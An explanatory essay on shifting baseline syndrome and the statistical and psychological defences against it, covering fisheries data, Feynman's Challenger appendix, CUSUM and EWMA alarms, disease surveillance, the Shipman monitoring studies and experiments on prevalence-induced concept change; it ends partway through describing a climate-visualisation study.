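# Fixed reference points and change alarms as defences against shifting standards

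## What is recalibration, and what defences are there against it?

Recalibration happens when people's standard of what is normal or alarming drifts towards their recent experience. It matters wherever people watch something that changes slowly, such as a fish stock, a patient's condition, the build-up of a foreign army or, more recently, the abilities of AI systems. Each new reading differs little from the last, which already seems normal, so people miss a change that would alarm anyone who saw it all at once. Ecologists study this as shifting baseline syndrome. The defences against it all fix something in advance, such as a number or a record, so that observers do not have to judge by their present sense of what is usual.

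A child's growth is an everyday example of gradual change. According to Cleveland Clinic's *How Tall Will Your Child Be?*, children grow about 5 to 6 centimetres a year between the age of three and puberty, or roughly 0.15 millimetres a day. Parents can't see that daily change, but it adds up to 35 or 40 centimetres over seven years. A grandparent who visits once a year notices the growth, as does anyone who compares the child's height with old pencil marks on the door frame.

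### Pauly's fisheries scientists

Daniel Pauly, a fisheries biologist at the University of British Columbia, named shifting baseline syndrome in a one-page essay in 1995. He had noticed that fisheries scientists judged the size and make-up of fish stocks against what they had found at the start of their own careers. Stocks had shrunk by the time one generation retired, and the next generation took those smaller stocks as its starting point. The profession could therefore lose sight of the total change even if each scientist was right about the change within a single career. Pauly called the result "a gradual accommodation of the creeping disappearance of resource species", as quoted in Undark's *Looking More Deeply Into the Past to Gauge the Planet’s Future*.

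Shifting baseline syndrome was observed before it was named. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) quotes H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries superintendent who in 1903 asked fishers whether the supply of Murray cod was holding up and found that their answers varied steadily with their age.

The size of a measured decline depends on the starting point. Burbank, Rolland and colleagues (2025), in *Substantial loss of trawlable biomass and lack of recovery*, analysed 51 years of a government trawl survey in the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence, Canada. From 1974 to 1991 the catch averaged 284 kilograms of fish per tow. It dropped sharply in 1992, then declined slowly to a mean of about 110, with a low of 62 in 2019. A scientist who took 110 as normal would see the 2019 figure as a fall of 44 per cent, but it is a fall of 78 per cent from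 the earlier average. Even that probably understates the loss, since commercial boats were fishing these waters before the survey began. Burbank and colleagues estimate that at least two generations of fisheries scientists have come and gone during the survey.

### Three routes to the same failure

Pauly's story combines several problems that can occur separately. The observer may adapt, the records may be lost, or the institution may rewrite its standard. A remedy for one can be useless against another.

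Most of the research concerns adaptation by the observer. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, collected 73 studies that compared the environmental norms of people of different ages or lengths of experience. In 55 of the 64 measures that showed a clear direction, older people held the higher baseline, meaning that they remembered a richer or healthier environment or perceived more change. This count ignores the size of each effect and whether it was statistically significant. None of the studies followed the same people over time, so they cannot distinguish a norm that drifts from a lasting difference between generations. Some older respondents may misremember, and few of the studies had historical data good enough to check. About 80 per cent of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others in primary industries,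 so the people whose job is to monitor and set targets remain largely unexamined. Alleway and colleagues also cite work in which shifting baseline syndrome had little or no influence on perceptions.

Norms can change well within one lifetime, too. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users*, a study of posts about the weather, cites a finding by Moore and others that the accepted idea of normal weather adjusts over about five years. As their surprise faded, people stopped remarking on extreme temperatures, but they still felt negatively about them. Standards also drift in laboratory tasks, over much shorter periods.

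The drift can go in either direction. In nine of the measures that Soga and Gaston counted, younger people had the higher baseline, though most of these results were not statistically significant. In *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2026) argue that people misperceive recovery as well as loss. They surveyed 1,018 people in Harbin, China, and compared their perceptions with measurements.

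When records are lost, even an observer with a perfectly steady standard has nothing to apply it to. Much of the world had no regular ecological monitoring until late in the twentieth century. Undark cites a 2010 study in which only 15 per cent of assessments of long-term population decline used data more than 100 years old. Even a century is too short for the hawksbill turtle, which people had decimated in places by 1800. Whaling logs, colonial diaries and restaurant menus contain some of the missing evidence, but conservation scientists often distrust it or lack the time to find it. A researcher in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* warned that recollections of past conditions become distorted over time and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

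An institution can rewrite its standard even when its records are complete and its staff remember everything. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his 1986 appendix to the report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman described how NASA loosened a rule for the turbine blades in the engines' fuel pumps. At first NASA seems to have certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failure. Because it kept replacing parts, it began applying the test to components instead of whole engines. Then blades began to crack, the earliest after 1,375 seconds of running at the equivalent of full power. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which removed the twofold safety margin. Finally officials counted a blade as failed only if it had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had yet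 failed.

Feynman wrote that the shuttle certification criteria had a "gradually decreasing strictness". The flight reviews documented the arguments for accepting each risk, so better archives would not have helped much. Not everyone had become used to the danger, since estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

Laws can also lock in a standard that has already slipped. The Solutions Journal describes mandates to rebuild fish populations to their level of about 20 years earlier, when stocks were already depleted compared with 50 years earlier.

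Replacing a reference point is sometimes justified, however. In 2015 the WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, redefined a climate "normal" as the average over the most recent 30 years, updated every decade. Farmers and power companies need to know what weather to expect now, and an old average would mislead them. But WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* (2021) recommends keeping 1961–1990 as a fixed period for tracking climate change. This is rebaselining, which means deliberately replacing one reference point with another while keeping the old one for the purpose it suits best.

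### Four defences

Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and falls by 1 per cent a month. After five years it is about 55, but no monthly reading is more than one point below the last.

A preset threshold is a value, chosen before the data arrive, that triggers a stated action when crossed. A level alarm compares the current value with the threshold, and with a threshold of 70 it would fire in the thirty-sixth month. Preset thresholds are mainly useful against the rewriting of standards, because people choose the number before they have a stake in the reading, and anyone who wants a looser one has to ask for it openly. This protection failed in Feynman's example, where the factor of two was a preset threshold and NASA kept getting round it by changing what it tested and what it called a failure. A threshold therefore needs fixed definitions as well as a fixed number. A threshold may also help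 an observer who has adapted, because it turns a gradual change into a yes or a no. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) supports this for climate data, where a two-valued display made the change seem larger to people.

An archived baseline is a record made at one time and kept for later comparison. It prevents the loss of records and lets a newcomer see the whole fall from 100, but only if the measurements remain comparable. The Canadian survey changed ships, gear and protocols over the years, and its analysts had to correct for each change. An archive also raises no alarm by itself, so somebody has to consult it. The oldest state on record is not always the right one to aim for. Alleway and colleagues warn against nostalgia for "pristine" landscapes, an idea that has left Indigenous people out of accounts of places they had long looked after.

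Step and trend alarms measure change. A step alarm fires when the change since the last reading is large, and a trend alarm fires when the slope over several readings is steep. Both guard against an observer who adapts, because they replace impression with calculation, and neither needs old records. They can fire while the level still looks healthy. MSD Manuals' *Physical Growth of Infants and Children* calls children's rate of growth a more sensitive measure than their height at a given age. The weakness of these alarms is that they use a moving baseline, one recomputed from recent data, which falls as the readings decline. In the example, neither a step alarm set at 5 per cent nor a trend alarm set at 2 per cent a month would ever fire.

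A cumulative alarm adds up the departures from a fixed reference point and fires when the sum grows large. Here the shortfalls from 100 are 1, then about 2, then about 3, and the total passes 20 in the sixth month. This is the defence designed to counter adaptation to slow change, but it depends on the reference point staying fixed. If an official resets the reference point to the current value every few months, the sum starts again from zero, so the alarm also needs a secure record and some protection against rewriting.

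### Reference, rule and response

Each of these defences has three parts: a reference, a rule for comparing new data with it, and a response rule, which states who must do what, and how soon, once the alarm fires. British guidance on infants who gain too little weight contains all three. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, uses a standard growth chart as the reference. Each centile line on the chart marks the weight below which a given percentage of children of that age fall. The comparison rule depends on birthweight. For a baby born between the 9th and 91st centiles, a fall across two or more of the spaces between lines is a reason for concern. For a baby born below that range the threshold is one space, and for a baby born above it, three. A current weight below the 2nd centile is a reason for concern whatever the birthweight. The response is a clinical,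 developmental and social assessment, a detailed feeding history, a management plan with specific goals and, if treatment in primary care fails, discussion with or referral to a specialist.

A defence can fail because a single part of it fails, as when nobody plots the weights on a good chart or nobody has the duty to answer a correct alarm.

### False alarms, misses and AUC

For a given indicator, lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses (events without an alarm) but adds false alarms (alarms without an event).

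In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospital patients, 20 will deteriorate. At one setting, an alarm fires for 16 of the 20 and wrongly for 98 of the other 980. At a more sensitive setting, it fires for 19 of the 20 and wrongly for 294 of the others. The second setting catches three more patients but adds 196 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real drops from 14 per cent to 6 per cent.

Researchers often summarise an indicator by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that it ranks a true case above a non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC covers every possible alarm point, so moving the alarm point doesn't change it. The imaginary hospital alarm would have an AUC of about 0.9, but most of its alarms would still be false because deterioration is rare. The AUC alone therefore isn't enough to judge whether an alarm is worth having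 on a ward.

Measuring more often has a similar drawback. NICE advises weighing a child of six to twelve months no more than once a fortnight in most cases, even when there is concern, because minor short-term changes may worry parents unnecessarily.

### What "worked" can mean

Saying that a defence worked may mean only that its alarm predicts the event. Misses, false alarms and AUC measure how well it predicts, and old data are often enough to test this.

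Even an alarm that predicts trouble is not guaranteed to change what people do. Feynman saw damage to the rubber seals on the shuttle's booster rockets as a clue that something was wrong, but officials took the earlier flights that had survived it as evidence of safety. Information alone may do little, because, as Soga and Gaston note, giving people facts about the environment often has a limited and short-lived effect.

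The claim that an alarm improves outcomes needs the most evidence, usually a comparison with similar places or patients that had no alarm. Even prompt action can come too late or address only part of the cause. In the Gulf of St. Lawrence, the survey showed the collapse, and in the 1990s Canada closed the cod and redfish fisheries and cut other quotas. Redfish recovered, but many of the other commercial stocks did not. Burbank and colleagues think a growing population of grey seals, which eat the fish that boats now leave, may be a large part of the reason.

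## How does an alarm that adds up small changes work?

Adding up the shortfalls, as in the example of the quantity that fell by 1 per cent a month, works when the readings are exact. Real readings also vary at random, and a running total of random movements can move far from zero even when nothing has changed. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a rule, known as the cumulative sum or CUSUM, that still adds up the changes but allows for this random variation. It began as a way to check the quality of factory products, and hospitals and public health agencies now use it too.

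### Page's rule

The CUSUM is a score, S, which starts at zero and changes with each new reading:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

An alarm fires when S exceeds a limit, h.

Here x(t) is the difference, in standard deviations, between the reading in period t and a fixed reference point. The standard deviation measures how widely readings scatter around their average when nothing is wrong. If a clinic normally sees 40 patients a day with a standard deviation of 5, a day with 50 patients gives an x of 2.

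The number k is the slack, which comes off the score in every period. With a k of 0.5, the day with 50 patients adds 1.5 to the score and a day with 40 subtracts 0.5. Page wanted the score, on average, to fall while quality was satisfactory and rise when it was not.

The "max" in the formula stops the score from falling below zero. Without that floor, a surgeon with several good years could build up a total of −8, and a new run of bad results would first have to bring the total back up to zero. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes this fault in simpler charts that plot a running total of observed minus expected complications, where good runs can mask bad ones.

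The slack comes from comparing two hypotheses. Suppose a hospital wants to detect a rise of δ standard deviations. For each reading x, its statistician can divide the probability of that reading if the rise has happened by its probability if it has not. When readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the logarithm of this ratio is δ(x − δ/2). The running sum of these logarithms measures the evidence for a rise. Dividing each logarithm by δ leaves x − δ/2, so the slack k is half the rise that the user most wants to catch. For a rise of one standard deviation, k is 0.5.

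Choosing k therefore means judging which changes matter. Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, stress that the user has to make this choice in advance. They also note that the CUSUM is proven optimal for a single jump of known size in independent readings. That proof doesn't cover a slow drift, but the rule still handles one fairly well.

### Shewhart charts and weighted averages

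Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart to industry in the 1920s. The basic chart tests each reading by itself, usually against limits three standard deviations above and below the centre line, so it is a level alarm. Twenty readings in a row at 1.5 standard deviations above the centre would not set it off, though they would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, does take earlier readings into account, but it gives them less and less weight:

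z(t) = λx(t) + (1 − λ)z(t−1)

Noor-ul-Amin, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine*, set λ at 0.2 in a chart of survival after heart surgery. The newest reading then has a weight of 20 per cent, the one before it 16 per cent and the one before that about 13 per cent. Averaging removes some of the noise, so the alarm limit can be lower. At this λ, a limit of about one standard deviation is equivalent to Shewhart's three.

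An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart compares a running average of the data with a fixed reference. The average follows recent data, but here it is the quantity being tested, not the baseline.

### A steady drift without noise

Suppose a quantity starts at its reference point and rises by 0.1 standard deviations per period, with no noise. The CUSUM has a k of 0.5 and an h of 5.

| Period | Departure from the fixed reference (limit 3) | Gap from the mean of the previous five periods (limit 3) | EWMA (limit 1) | CUSUM (limit 5) |
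|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.02, alarm | 4.5 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.11 | 5.5, alarm |
| 30 | 3.0, alarm | 0.3 | 2.60 | 32.5 |

The mean of the previous five periods always equals the value three periods ago, so the gap stays at 0.3 and that alarm never fires, even though the quantity is ten standard deviations above where it began by period 100.

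The fixed-level alarm fires at period 30, while the CUSUM fires at period 15, when the quantity has risen half as far. For the first five periods the departures don't exceed the slack, so the CUSUM score stays at zero. After that the score grows by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and it passes 5 at the tenth increment.

The EWMA fires one period before the CUSUM, so it makes little difference here whether an alarm adds up past readings or averages them. Comparing the data with a fixed reference, which both do, matters much more. The arithmetic would be the same for monthly scores on a test of AI systems, if someone had fixed the reference and the unit.

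A CUSUM also gives a rough date for when the trouble started, which is the last time the score was zero. Cordier and colleagues use that date to mark the beginning of a bad spell on a surgeon's chart. In the example, it is period 5, a little after the drift began.

### The price in false alarms

When the readings are noisy, each of these alarms will eventually fire even if nothing has changed. The average run length, which is the mean number of readings before an alarm, should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a real change. The documentation for the statistics package SAS describes how to choose h and k to get the desired average run length in each case.

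For independent, normally distributed readings, a Shewhart chart with limits on both sides gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. With only the upper limit, it gives one about every 740 readings. The CUSUM in the example gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one every 930 readings. It also detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation much faster, in about 10 readings on average, compared with 44 for the upper Shewhart limit. The Shewhart chart is a little faster at detecting a sudden jump of three standard deviations, taking 2 readings on average compared with 2.6 for the CUSUM.

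Making the CUSUM more sensitive causes many more false alarms. Lowering h from 5 to 4 would bring the alarm in the drift example forward by one period, but false alarms would come nearly three times as often, about every 340 readings. Removing the slack would bring the alarm forward to period 10, but noise alone would set it off about every 38 readings.

An error in the reference point has the same effect. If the true normal level is half a standard deviation above the reference, the CUSUM adds that error to its total every period, and the average run length falls from 930 to 38. A Shewhart chart is less affected because it doesn't accumulate the error.

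Noise also reduces the CUSUM's lead over the level alarm in the example. A random high reading on top of a partial drift can cross the level alarm's limit, so that alarm fires at about period 18 or 19 on average instead of 30. The CUSUM tends to fire earlier too, but by less.

The moving baseline still does badly. With noise and no drift, its alarm has about a 0.3 per cent chance of firing in any given period. The drift raises this to about 0.7 per cent, and it stays there however high the quantity climbs.

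### How a moving baseline absorbs an outbreak

Disease surveillance often depends on moving baselines, because a new system may have no older data and illness varies with the seasons. One example is the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), developed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which health departments can set up for a short event such as the Olympic Games. Each day it compares the number of patients who have a given set of symptoms with recent counts.

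The simplest of its three methods, C1, uses the previous seven days as its baseline. An alarm fires when today's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean, with both the mean and the standard deviation calculated from those seven days. If an outbreak builds up gradually, its early cases enter the baseline. They raise the mean and often the standard deviation, so later counts must be higher to trigger an alarm.

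The C2 method leaves a gap, or guard band, between the baseline and the present. It skips the two most recent days and uses the seven days before them as the baseline. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009) explain in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* that the gap keeps the upswing of an outbreak out of the baseline. The third method, C3, combines C2 results from three successive days.

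Fricker and colleagues tested the methods on simulated outbreaks lasting 3 to 15 days. They set the alarm limits so that each method gave a false signal once every 100 days on average. For the largest outbreaks in one set of simulations, C1 missed more long outbreaks than shorter ones. If it didn't signal early, the outbreak became part of the baseline it used for comparison. The guard band in C2 removed much of this problem.

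Even so, C2 missed most outbreaks. C1 and C2 caught about 25 to 35 per cent of medium-sized simulated outbreaks, whereas a CUSUM with an eight-week baseline caught nearly 80 per cent of the longest of these. Part of the advantage came from the longer baseline, but in a further comparison the CUSUM also beat a Shewhart rule that used the same eight weeks. The simulated data were idealised, with smooth seasons and outbreaks that rose and fell in straight lines.

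Tokars and colleagues added artificial one-day increases to real patient counts and held alerts to 1 per cent of days. After one other adjustment to C2, lengthening the baseline from 7 to 28 days raised the share of these increases detected in hospital emergency data from 50 to 63 per cent. The longer baseline gave a steadier estimate of the standard deviation.

With a guard band, the baseline still absorbs a slow change, only later. Adding a two-period gap to the five-period baseline in the drift example would widen the difference from 0.3 to 0.5, still far below the limit of 3. The real C2 is also less sensitive to a trend because the trend inflates the standard deviation as well as the mean. If a count rises by the same amount every day, without noise, then once the rise fills the baseline window the C2 statistic is 2.78, below the limit of 3, whether the count rises by 1 case a day or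 by 100.

The CUSUM that Fricker and colleagues recommend would also miss such a rise. They fit a trend line to the previous eight weeks, use it to forecast today's count, and apply the CUSUM to the forecast errors. A steady rise soon becomes part of the forecast and leaves no error to add up. This suits people looking for a two-week outbreak on top of a winter increase, but it removes the protection against slow change.

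### Bristol and Shipman

Two British medical scandals led statisticians to ask whether such methods could have raised the alarm sooner. The scandals were the deaths after children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary and the murders of more than 200 patients by Harold Shipman, their family doctor.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, re-examined both sets of records. Their test closely resembles the CUSUM and adds up the same kind of evidence, but its running total can fall below zero, and it can also end with a finding that performance is acceptable.

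Because patients differ in their risk of dying, these methods score each death or survival according to the patient's expected risk. Cordier and colleagues set out the usual formula. In a test for a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient with an expected risk of 10 per cent adds 0.60 to the score, while a death at an expected risk of 50 per cent adds only 0.29. Survival lowers the score by 0.10 at 10 per cent risk and by 0.41 at 50 per cent.

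Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied the test to Bristol's operations on children under one year old between 1984 and 1995. They concluded that it could have signalled after publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register, which collected results from heart units. The method depends heavily on a comparison group because a hospital can count its own deaths as they happen, but can't tell whether there are too many without using results from elsewhere to know how many to expect.

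For Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, the alarm would have sounded in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and the comparator. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, describe a woman he killed in January 1986 as the 65th of 260 confirmed or probable victims. An alarm at the end of 1985 would therefore have come before about three-quarters of the killings. An alarm in 1997, the year before his arrest, would have come after most of them.

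Shipman's own record would have been a poor baseline because it included murders going back to the 1970s. Richard Baker, who reviewed Shipman's practice for the government in 2001, instead compared the death certificates Shipman signed for people who died at home or in his practice with those signed by other local doctors. Baker estimated an excess of 175 deaths among women and 49 among men aged 65 and over, almost exactly the number of victims in that age group whom the public inquiry later confirmed. Leaving out hospital deaths probably made the signal clearer, but the analyst had reason to choose that measure because the murders were already known.

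Hindsight also helped the researchers because they knew which doctor and which hospital to examine, and could choose the starting date and alarm limits after the event. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also applied the test to a team of adult heart surgeons in London and found no significant deviation, which is some reassurance about false alarms. But Spiegelhalter and Best call the 1985 detection only theoretical, because nobody had data on death rates for individual family doctors at the time.

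### Eleven other doctors

A fairer test is to run the chart on many doctors at once. At the request of the Shipman Inquiry, researchers at Imperial College London applied a CUSUM to 1,009 family doctors, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors crossed the alarm limit, including Shipman. According to a witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into the case of the nurse Lucy Letby, his signal came about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, but it would have shown only that he was an outlier and would not have identified him as a murderer.

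Death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors, even after adjustment for patients' ages, so the Imperial researchers had to set their alarm to detect a very large rise, of four standard deviations. In the early 1990s Shipman had about 10 excess deaths a year, or 1.7 on the study's standardised scale (Thomas 2003, *Could maths have caught Shipman?*). The slack is usually set at half the target rise. If the researchers did this, the slack was 2, and a steady excess of 1.7 would not have built up a score. By 1998 Shipman had nearly 40 excess deaths, or 6.6 on the same scale.

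*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) followed up five of the other eleven doctors, all five of them in West Sussex. Their patients' death rates were 1.45 to 2.39 times the county average, after adjustment for age and sex. Two experienced doctors reviewed the notes of 153 patients who had died and found no evidence of poor care, though in 39 cases the notes contained too little information for either reviewer to be confident about certifying the death.

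The most likely explanation was that these doctors had many nursing-home residents on their lists. Among the five, the death rate rose almost in line with the share of deaths in nursing homes. The reference point was wrong for such doctors, and the CUSUM added up the error year after year. Billett and colleagues caution that a nursing-home effect doesn't rule out bad care in the homes. They also found the investigation slow and expensive, even though it covered only one year for each doctor.

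A national system would have produced many more such cases. England and Wales had at least 27,000 family doctors, and Spiegelhalter and Best point out that standard alarm limits balance misses against false alarms for only one doctor at a time. If each doctor's chart received one reading a year, and chance alone set off an alarm once every 930 readings on average, there would be about 29 false alarms a year. They still thought monitoring was feasible with good data, but as a screening tool whose alarms should lead to a cautious investigation in stages.

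Hospitals in England have had such a system since 2007. It applies CUSUM charts to deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports that its alerts played a critical part in starting the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which exposed severe failings in emergency care. Researchers have tested separately, in surgery, whether using control charts also saves patients.

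## Can people hold a standard steady by trying?

People mostly can't hold a standard steady by trying, at least in the laboratory. Their standards moved even when psychologists warned them that the mix of cases was about to change, told them to keep their standard fixed and offered them money for consistency. Feedback after each answer on whether it was right had a much bigger effect, though it pushed the standard in the opposite direction. Having people choose their criteria before they saw the evidence worked best, but that experiment dealt with bias towards existing beliefs, not slow drift.

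### Dots, faces and research proposals

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, each for half a second. The colours ran from very purple to very blue, and the students pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. For one group, about half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, that share was 50 per cent for the first 200 dots, fell in steps over the next 150 and then stayed at 6 per cent.

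The first group judged the colours the same way at the end as at the beginning. The second group began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a concept as examples of it become rare.

More complex judgements shifted too. In one experiment, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to count milder ones as threats. In another, 84 students acted as an ethics board for 240 proposed studies. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

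Levari and colleagues present the size of the shift in graphs and regression coefficients, which are hard to convert into everyday units. As a rough guide, *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports a shift of 0.6 standard deviations in a pilot for a later experiment with a similar task.

### Warnings, instructions and money

Levari and colleagues then tried to prevent the shift. They told one set of students in advance that blue dots would become less common, but their concept of blue still widened.

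The next experiment had 91 students in four groups. One group saw a stable mix of dots, while blue dots became rare for the other three. Of those three, the first had no special instructions. The researchers told students in the second to do their best to answer the same way if they saw the same dot again. The third had that instruction and the chance of a $10 bonus, which would go to the five most consistent participants.

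All three groups shifted. The coefficient for the difference from the stable group was about 22 with no instruction, 28 with the instruction alone and 15 with the instruction and the money. By this measure, the instruction and money together reduced the shift by about 30 per cent, while the instruction alone increased it. Both differences were statistically significant, but each group had only about 23 people, so it would be unwise to conclude that telling people to be consistent makes them worse at it.

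A bigger prize might have helped more. Still, the students could not check a new answer against their old ones. They could only roughly remember the standard they had used, and someone whose memory of a standard has shifted will feel consistent.

People's standards shifted about as much when blue dots dropped from 50 to 6 per cent all at once as when they declined in steps. Warning people did not prevent the shift either, so knowing about a change does not seem to restore the old standard.

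### When the threat is growing

In most of these experiments, the thing people were looking for became rarer, and the danger was false alarms. When people recalibrate to a growing threat, they instead stop counting cases that would once have alarmed them, so the danger is misses.

Only one of the seven studies tested an increase in prevalence. Levari and colleagues made dots from the blue half more common, raising their share from 6 to 50 per cent. Participants' concept of blue narrowed, and they rejected some dots they had earlier called blue. This fits the idea that a standard follows recent experience whichever way that experience changes.

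However, this is thin evidence about growing threats. The 22 students were judging coloured dots, with nothing at stake. The researchers did not repeat this version with faces or research proposals. They also did not warn, instruct or pay anyone in it, so those aids remain untested when the thing being judged becomes more common, which is the case that matters most here. The blue dots became more common but not bluer, whereas a growing threat often produces cases more extreme than any before. The students also classified single dots, while someone watching a fish stock or a foreign army has to judge whether the whole situation has got worse.

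### Why the standard moves

One explanation is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s. It holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among recent items.

Suppose the dots run from 0 (most purple) to 1 (most blue), and people call a dot blue when the average of its position in that range and its rank, the share of other dots it is bluer than, exceeds 0.5. While the colours are evenly spread, a dot at 0.4 is bluer than 40 per cent of the others. Its average is 0.4, so people don't call it blue. When only 6 per cent of dots come from the blue half, the same dot is bluer than about 75 per cent of the others. Its average rises to 0.58, and people now call it blue. The dividing line has moved from 0.5 to about 0.35, although nobody decided to move it.

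If this is right, an experimenter should be able to cancel the shift by adding dots bluer than all the others, which would lower the range position of every other dot. Levari tested this idea in a 2022 paper. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report that widening the range in this way reduced or eliminated the effect. This supports the theory, but widening the range is little use as a defence because people who monitor the real world can't choose which extremes they see. The theory also implies that a given case will seem milder as a threat grows, because it falls in rank as severe cases become common and in range position as new extremes appear.

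Another explanation is sequential effects, in which the preceding items and answers bias the next judgement. After several purple dots, for instance, an ambiguous dot may look bluer by contrast. These effects occur even when the mix of items is stable, and a model of them can account for the size of the shift in judgements of dots, faces and research proposals.

The explanations are hard to separate. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, range-frequency theory and a model in which people keep adjusting their decision point both predicted the size and timing of the colour shift. The same researchers asked people how similar the colours looked, without asking them to name any, and found that these ratings also changed with the mix. If the dots come to look different, that would help explain why it achieves so little when people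 resolve to use the word "blue" consistently.

### Feedback on every answer

Levari's original participants never learned whether their answers were correct. Lyu and colleagues ran a similar task online, with and without this feedback, and analysed the results of 51 people. Each person judged 600 dots in each condition. After the first 200, the share from the blue half dropped from 50 to 10 per cent without warning.

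Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the original experiments. With feedback, they called fewer dots of every colour blue, and some rejected even dots at the bluest end of the range. A second experiment used shapes between rounded and bumpy and gave similar results, except that people who had feedback first did not widen the concept afterwards. In the pilot, the shift with feedback was 1.2 standard deviations, twice as large as the shift without it and in the opposite direction.

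So feedback replaced one drift with another instead of holding the standard steady. Researchers already knew about the second drift from studies of visual search. When guns and knives became rarer in a simulated baggage check, people missed a larger share of them.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep track of different things with and without feedback. Without feedback, people who notice that they are answering "blue" less often may suspect that they have become too strict, and relax. With feedback, they can see their mistakes, most of which are now false alarms because most dots are not blue, so they become stricter. That makes sense for someone who wants the fewest errors overall, but not for someone whose main job is to avoid misses.

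Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found much the same when people searched for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, they missed more Ts when the letter was present in 20 per cent of displays than in 80 per cent. Without feedback, misses did not reliably change, but false alarms were more common at 20 per cent. The first result is encouraging for growing threats, because people who had feedback missed fewer targets when targets were common.

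It is unclear how long the benefit of feedback lasts. In the shape experiment, people kept the strict standard they had learned even after the feedback stopped. But Albrecht and Spektor cite studies of emotion recognition in which adults and children learned a consistent boundary, then shifted it sharply once feedback ended and the mix of emotions changed.

Giving feedback on every case is also impractical, because if the right answers were already known, no observer would be needed. Lyu and colleagues suggest mixing a few cases with known answers into a radiologist's ordinary work and giving feedback on those. These cases would serve as a fixed reference point, but they would add to the workload, and the effect of such occasional feedback is unknown.

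Showing people examples may not be enough to hold their standard steady. In control experiments, Lyu and colleagues found that whether people saw examples did not affect the shift. In the main shape experiment, the examples people saw beforehand were clear cases of each type, which give little help in deciding where the line falls. A borderline example kept in view throughout might work better.

### Who is affected?

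The effect is not universal. Albrecht and Spektor cite studies of body size in which changing the frequency of thin bodies altered young women's judgements but not young men's. They suggest that social expectations may determine when the effect appears. But one of the studies they cite did find a shift in young men's judgements when the frequency of muscular bodies changed.

Ammalainen and Eppinger note in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that some people, particularly older adults, do not seem susceptible to shifting standards. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners showed no shift in either direction when they received no feedback. The students in the original experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how experienced professionals behave.

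Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network with a short-term memory to sort numbers into two classes, one of which became rare. The network then became biased towards the common class and correctly classified only 61 per cent of the numbers in the rare one, the opposite of what people did in Levari's experiments. They conclude that simple learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the human effect. But the network had learned from correct answers, so it is more like the participants in Lyu's study who received feedback, and their judgements shifted in the same direction as the network's.

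### A frozen lake and a temperature graph

If people can't keep their standard fixed, a better display of the data might at least make a change harder to overlook. Grace Liu, Jake Snell, Thomas Griffiths and Rachit Dubey tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. Liu had studied the history of skating on Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey. The lake froze nearly every winter as recently as the late 1960s, but by 2021 the chance of it freezing was only about 20 per cent, according to Princeton University (2021).

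The main experiments had 799 participants. In the first, people read about a fictional town where residents liked to skate on the lake. Some then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a chart of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the two sets of data so that the trends were equally strong.

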